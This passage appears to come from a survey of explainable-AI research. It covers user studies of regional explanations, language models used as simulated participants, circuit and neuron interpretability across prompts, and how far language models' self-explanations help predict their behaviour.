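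They also asked participants to change one feature of a case so that the network would put it in the other class. People were less accurate at this than at predicting a class. Some repeated a change that had worked before, which was the least effective strategy. For regional explanations, questions about changes are particularly important near the threshold, because a person who can price houses on either side may not realise that extending a house across it changes which factors apply.

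Earlier comparisons of rules and weights have produced conflicting results. Rawshan and colleagues cite a study in which anchors (rules that state where they apply) improved the precision of people's predictions and reduced their effort in some tasks. Precision is measured only on cases people are willing to predict, so a rule with a stated scope can improve it by showing people when not to guess. A broader study found that LIME's weights helped people predict a model more than rules did, and a large comparison found decision trees easier to interpret than weights. Since the better format seems to depend on the model and the task, results for house prices may not apply to a medical model with sharp cut-offs.

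A test of regional explanations could allow "I don't know" as an answer, as the work on anchors did. Someone who has learned only the typical explanation would ideally give that answer for a very large house. If they had to give an estimate, the test wouldn't show whether they knew that the explanation didn't apply.

### Learning a second explanation from the first

Wang and colleagues tested whether people learn a second explanation better when they see how it differs from one they already know. They did not retest regions, because they thought Bo and colleagues had already covered them. One study, with 400 participants, used related prediction tasks, such as predicting the risks of diabetes and heart disease. Another, with 222 participants, used predictions of the same outcome from different features. Both studies had a health version and an air pollution version, and each participant completed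 20 trials.

Everyone saw the same explanation for the first task or set of features. For the second, some participants saw a separate explanation and others saw the changes from the first one. A third group saw no explanation for the second, which provides the baseline that the house price study lacks. In the study of related tasks, another group saw only the first task's explanation again.

| | Related tasks | Different features |
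|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the second explanation's estimates | Better with changes | No significant difference |
| Recalling the second explanation's factors | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Judging how the two explanations are related | Mostly better with changes | Better with changes |

The table compares the groups that saw changes with those that saw separate explanations. Showing changes helped people understand how the explanations were related, but it didn't reliably help them remember the new factors. Similarly, for houses, incremental explanations had no significant advantage over separate ones in recall.

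In both studies, people who had seen the changes also reproduced the first explanation's estimates more accurately than people who had seen separate explanations, although everyone had seen the first explanation in the same form. Repetition could explain this, because a display of changes shows the original factors again each time. The memory model makes the same prediction for base factors.

These studies mainly measured how closely people reproduced the explanation's estimate, not the network's output, so a person could score well with an unfaithful explanation. The advantage also depended on how complex the changes were. The table that converts one set of features into another overwhelmed some participants, and two of the students interviewed did not understand it. Wang and colleagues expect changes between regions to be easier than changes between tasks, because adding is easier than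 multiplying, but they did not test this.

When people had no explanation for the second task, they tended to reuse the one for the first. Some copied its factors unchanged, and one person adjusted them by about 10%. If atypical cases are left unexplained, readers could easily apply the explanation of typical cases to them instead of treating them as unknown.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

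Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with language models. The language model reads explanations of another model, the task model, and predicts the task model's outputs on new cases. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that a high score in such a test may depend little on the explanations.

They used four language models to predict how text classifiers would label film reviews, news stories, short biographies and other texts. The explanations highlighted important words, described concepts the classifier used or gave reasons in ordinary language. With three of the four models, explanations improved the predictions only slightly. With the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern was reversed.

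The language models could often solve the classification task themselves. Poché and colleagues selected texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A language model that always gave the true label would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. On several data sets, language models that saw only the task and the names of the classes matched it more than 70% of the time. To reach 70%, a language model that matches every correct label must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

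0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

This can happen if the same texts are difficult for both the language model and the classifier. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" forces the language model to learn what the labels mean from the explanations, but this remedy also rewards explanations that reveal the names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that just named the predicted class, for example by linking Class 0 to the word "surgeon". It scored higher than every real concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

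The same shortcuts could affect tests on atypical cases. A language model that knows how house prices usually behave could predict that a mansion costs more than a cottage without reading any factors. The test would be more informative if it included cases where the model being explained behaves differently from what people would expect, such as a region where a feature's effect is reversed. People also have expectations about house prices, which is why Baer and colleagues used artificial curves that nobody could classify from experience.

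Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the task model's mistakes, using tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, adding a baseline that reveals only the class names, and reporting results separately for several language models. Explanations made the clearest difference on a data set of easily confused emotions, where direct classification was hardest. The language models in the study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models or ones that reason might make more use of the explanations. Even those models wouldn't be good substitutes for people, because a language model with the explanation in its prompt doesn't have to remember any factors, and forgetting them was a large part of why people struggled in the house price study.

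## Typical and atypical inputs in language models

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. The text has no columns like living area or grade, so there is no obvious feature to set a threshold on. Researchers have defined regions in other ways, depending on what they want to explain.

| What needs explaining | What serves as a region | How a new input gets its region |
|---|---|---|
| An attention head | Texts with the same structure, such as nesting depth | By inspecting the text |
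| A circuit | Prompts with similar wording or word order, or a cluster of prompts | By inspecting the prompt; clusters have no settled method |
| A neuron or feature | A range of activation | By running the model |
| A single answer | Questions that differ slightly from the original | By comparing the questions |

Attention heads are the parts of a model that combine information from earlier positions in a text, giving some positions more weight than others. A circuit is the set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers.

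### Simplified models of nested brackets

Researchers often simplify an attention head to find out how it works. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the simplified version still matches the model on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers, the standard type of language model, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket.

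A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The trained models appeared to find it in two steps. The first layer calculated the nesting depth at each position, and the second layer used the depth to attend to the right opening bracket. This worked well on new sequences:

| Test sequences | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, with different bracket types | 100% |
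| New patterns | Nearly 100% |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% |

An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a list for each earlier position, called a key. The better the match, the more weight the earlier position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- Projection keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
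- Clustering replaces each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best match.

They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention doesn't depend on any data.

On familiar patterns, a projection onto four of the 32 dimensions gave the same prediction as the full model almost every time. On new patterns, the two predictions often differed, although the full model was still nearly always right. Clustering had the same problem. Both methods kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost some detail. That was enough for the familiar patterns, but on new ones the simplified models often attended to a bracket too early in the sequence. Even with eight dimensions, the projection got some cases wrong at depths of 11 and 12 that the full model got right.

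One-hot attention matched the model on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. At these depths, the model sometimes gave the most weight to the right bracket but still made the wrong prediction, because it gave too much weight to other positions. One-hot attention avoids these mistakes by removing the weight on other positions.

Someone who relied on the projection to decide what the full model can do would underestimate its ability to handle new inputs, and could miss a capability that needs safeguards. With one-hot attention, they would expect the model to succeed in cases where it fails. Since a simplified model can err in either direction, a safety margin in one direction can't correct for its errors.

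Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test with larger models that predict the next character of code. The models had four layers with four heads each and were trained on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same when the full model was right. The simplified models matched the full ones better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not been trained on. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

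The gap between Java and the other languages was larger for closing brackets and for names already used in the function than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head lowered the match on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. An average over all characters would mostly hide the drop on repeated names.

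Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The simplifications were fitted to familiar sequences, so they may omit directions that matter only for new ones. A projection can also discard a feature that is important for new inputs, even if the data include such inputs, because the feature accounts for little of the variation in the queries and keys. They propose refitting on unfamiliar inputs, which could help with the first cause, but didn't test it. They also didn't try separate simplifications for shallow and deep nesting, which would be the closest equivalent to regional explanations. Their models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time.

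*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to make AI research more scientific, argues that all interpretations should be tested this way. An interpretation that has identified a real mechanism should predict the model's behaviour on inputs that preserve the mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. For the bracket models, this means predicting the depths at which they will fail.

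### Circuits across prompts

Researchers usually look for a circuit by collecting prompts for one task, scoring how much each connection contributes to the answer, and averaging the scores over all the prompts. The connections with the highest averages form the circuit. They then switch off the rest of the model and measure how much of its performance remains:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

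The scores measure how much more weight the model gives to the right answer than to a wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a single circuit can score well even when the prompts need two different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with "entity binding" prompts, which list the object in each of several boxes and end with a question about one box. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that each contain 5% of the model's connections.

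| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts works for both tasks because it contains parts of both circuits. Of its connections, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A mixed circuit would therefore pass the group-by-group test described earlier. An analyst has to find a separate circuit for each group and test it on the other group to detect the mixture.

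Averaging can also exclude a rare mechanism. Suppose one connection scores 1 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.1 on every prompt. The first averages 0.05, so it ranks below the second even though it is essential for the atypical prompts.

Rai and colleagues then tested whether prompts for the same task share a circuit. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and used 600 prompts to find each variant's circuit. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, testing each variant's circuit on 200 prompts from the other variant in the pair. In the table, "names" refers to sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna".

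| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each circuit explained the other's variant in fewer than a third of the pairs. About three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so this result mostly reflects that task. In one Qwen2.5-7B example, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other's mechanism, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

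### Grouping prompts by circuit

Rai and colleagues also tried to find such groups automatically, by applying to circuits the idea of grouping cases by their explanations. Their method lists the connections that contribute most to the answer for each prompt, compresses each list to 20 numbers, clusters the compressed lists and finds a separate circuit for each cluster.

For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the method put between 87% and 100% of prompts into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits then clearly explained different variants, while random groups produced a boundary in only two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The tests also favored the method, because Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the true number of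 variants. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster and what to do with clusters that people can't describe.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found groups that are easier to describe. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the names task and clustered the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups according to which name came first in the sentence, so a reader can tell which group a new prompt belongs to from the order of the names. The same rule may not hold for another model. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more groups, which followed the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

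Each group also gets its own explanation, which is an actual circuit from the group, the one most similar on average to the rest. In GPT-2 Small, the two representative circuits share many components, including the attention head that copies the right name into the answer, but the head receives different information in each. It uses a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair" when the right name comes second, and more general signals about sentence structure when the right name comes first. This resembles a shared base with increments, although Franco and colleagues didn't fit the circuits that way. The labels come from another language model, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B passed a test of whether their label fitted better than chance.

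In a model trained on many languages, circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by sentence structure and then by language. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits overlapped the most. An explanation of the English circuit would therefore identify many of the right components for Portuguese but miss some of the signals between those components.

How similar two circuits look also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits in five models, using 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. For each task, they collected the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits and measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit these shared parts covered. The median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but 3.9% when they were individual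 neurons.

Different tasks used largely the same heads and blocks, so the high figure doesn't show that each task has one mechanism. With the same tracing method, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but varied too much between prompts to describe the task as a whole. This trade-off is similar to that between global and local explanations of tabular models.

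The circuit found for a task also depends on the tracing method. Li and Subramani used two methods and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts that appear in either circuit. For the same task, circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56, when they came from the same method. An analyst who groups prompts by circuit should therefore check whether a second tracing method gives similar groups.

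### Neurons and features at different strengths

Researchers also explain individual neurons or features in a model by describing the texts that activate them. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activity, can find features by expressing that activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers usually show another language model the texts that activate the neuron or feature most strongly and ask what the texts have in common. The resulting description covers extreme cases and may not fit the weaker activations that make up most of the neuron's activity.

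Earlier work on image recognition suggested that such a description can leave out a lot. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gave each neuron a separate explanation for each range of activation. About 85% of the 128 neurons inspected responded to unrelated concepts when all ranges were included. An earlier study of only the highest range had put the figure at 31%.

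*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) tests several descriptions per neuron in language models. The method takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of activations, groups them by meaning into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. To score a description, the method prompts a language model to write ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that a text from this set activates the neuron more strongly than a random text, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows average scores for about 60 neurons or features per model.

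| Model and part | Best of five descriptions | Average of the five | Single description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions beat a single description for neurons but not for features. However, the best of five has an advantage because it is chosen after seeing the scores. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the single description. The best of five real descriptions scored well above that, so the real descriptions contain information about the neurons. But the average of the five was no better than a single description, and the test doesn't measure whether the five together cover everything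 that activates a neuron.

The researchers also wrote new descriptions for GPT-2 XL from texts at different levels of activation. The best of five descriptions scored 0.85 for the top quarter of activations and 0.69 for the bottom quarter, little more than the 0.65 for mismatched descriptions. This suggests that weak activations are harder to describe, but because each level had its own descriptions, it doesn't show whether descriptions of the strongest activations hold for weaker ones. A direct test would check the top quarter's descriptions against texts from the other three quarters.

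Another approach, NeuronLens, links each concept to a range of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron (*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2025). It calculates the range from the mean and standard deviation of the activation on texts about that concept. A wider range covers more of these texts but also includes more texts about other things. These ranges are the closest equivalent to a threshold on living area, but a person can't tell a neuron's activation from the text without running the model, so the ranges can explain what a model has done but can't be used in forward simulation.

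Regions can also be defined by several neurons together. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the region of inputs that activate one neuron can be too broad, because it may include several unrelated concepts. Specifying whether every neuron is active can give regions that are too small, since even 20 neurons have about a million possible combinations. The paper proposes an intermediate level, where a few chosen neurons must be active and the others can be either.

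Dividing the model's activity into more features doesn't solve the problem by itself. *FADE* (2025) compares features from two sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. The larger autoencoder's features did not match their descriptions any better, possibly because finer distinctions are harder to put into words.

### Predicting a model from its own explanations

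Language models can also explain their answers in words. Such an explanation is local, and researchers test it by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to slightly different questions. These altered questions make up the region in which the explanation is tested, so the result depends on how researchers choose them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took their questions from seven tabular data sets and rewrote each row as text. A model might read a description of a patient, judge whether the patient has heart disease and explain its answer. The altered question described another real patient who differed in at most two features. This avoided the unrealistic cases that artificial changes can create. Five other language models then predicted the answer to the altered question, with and without the explanation. The study covered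 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, and measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and in percentage points from about 4 to 11. The model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't work out from the question and answer.

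Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered question wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, even though the same principle would again have favoured continuing.

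Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models. The yes-or-no questions required general knowledge and were altered in several ways, such as by replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some". Explanations helped people predict the answers to the altered questions. They also raised the prediction accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it predicted more answers correctly without an explanation.

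The gain also depended on how the questions were altered. One method added background facts. With these facts, the stronger model was right 63% of the time even without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker model, so the explanation had less to add. A low gain on such questions doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is poor.

A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared different kinds of explanation. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exact matches across 1,204 pairs of questions.

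| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Only part of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning comes from information about the model. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when it predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. This is probably because reasoning about one question can reveal facts in the passage that help answer the next. As with other tests that use language models as stand-ins for users, a high score may partly reflect knowledge of the task rather than of the model.

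These studies mostly used questions with a fixed form and a short answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) covers less typical cases, in which models made mistakes or behaved unusually in response to open-ended prompts. Five language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted what two Qwen models would do when the prompt changed. Explanations from the Qwen models did not improve the predictions. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour.
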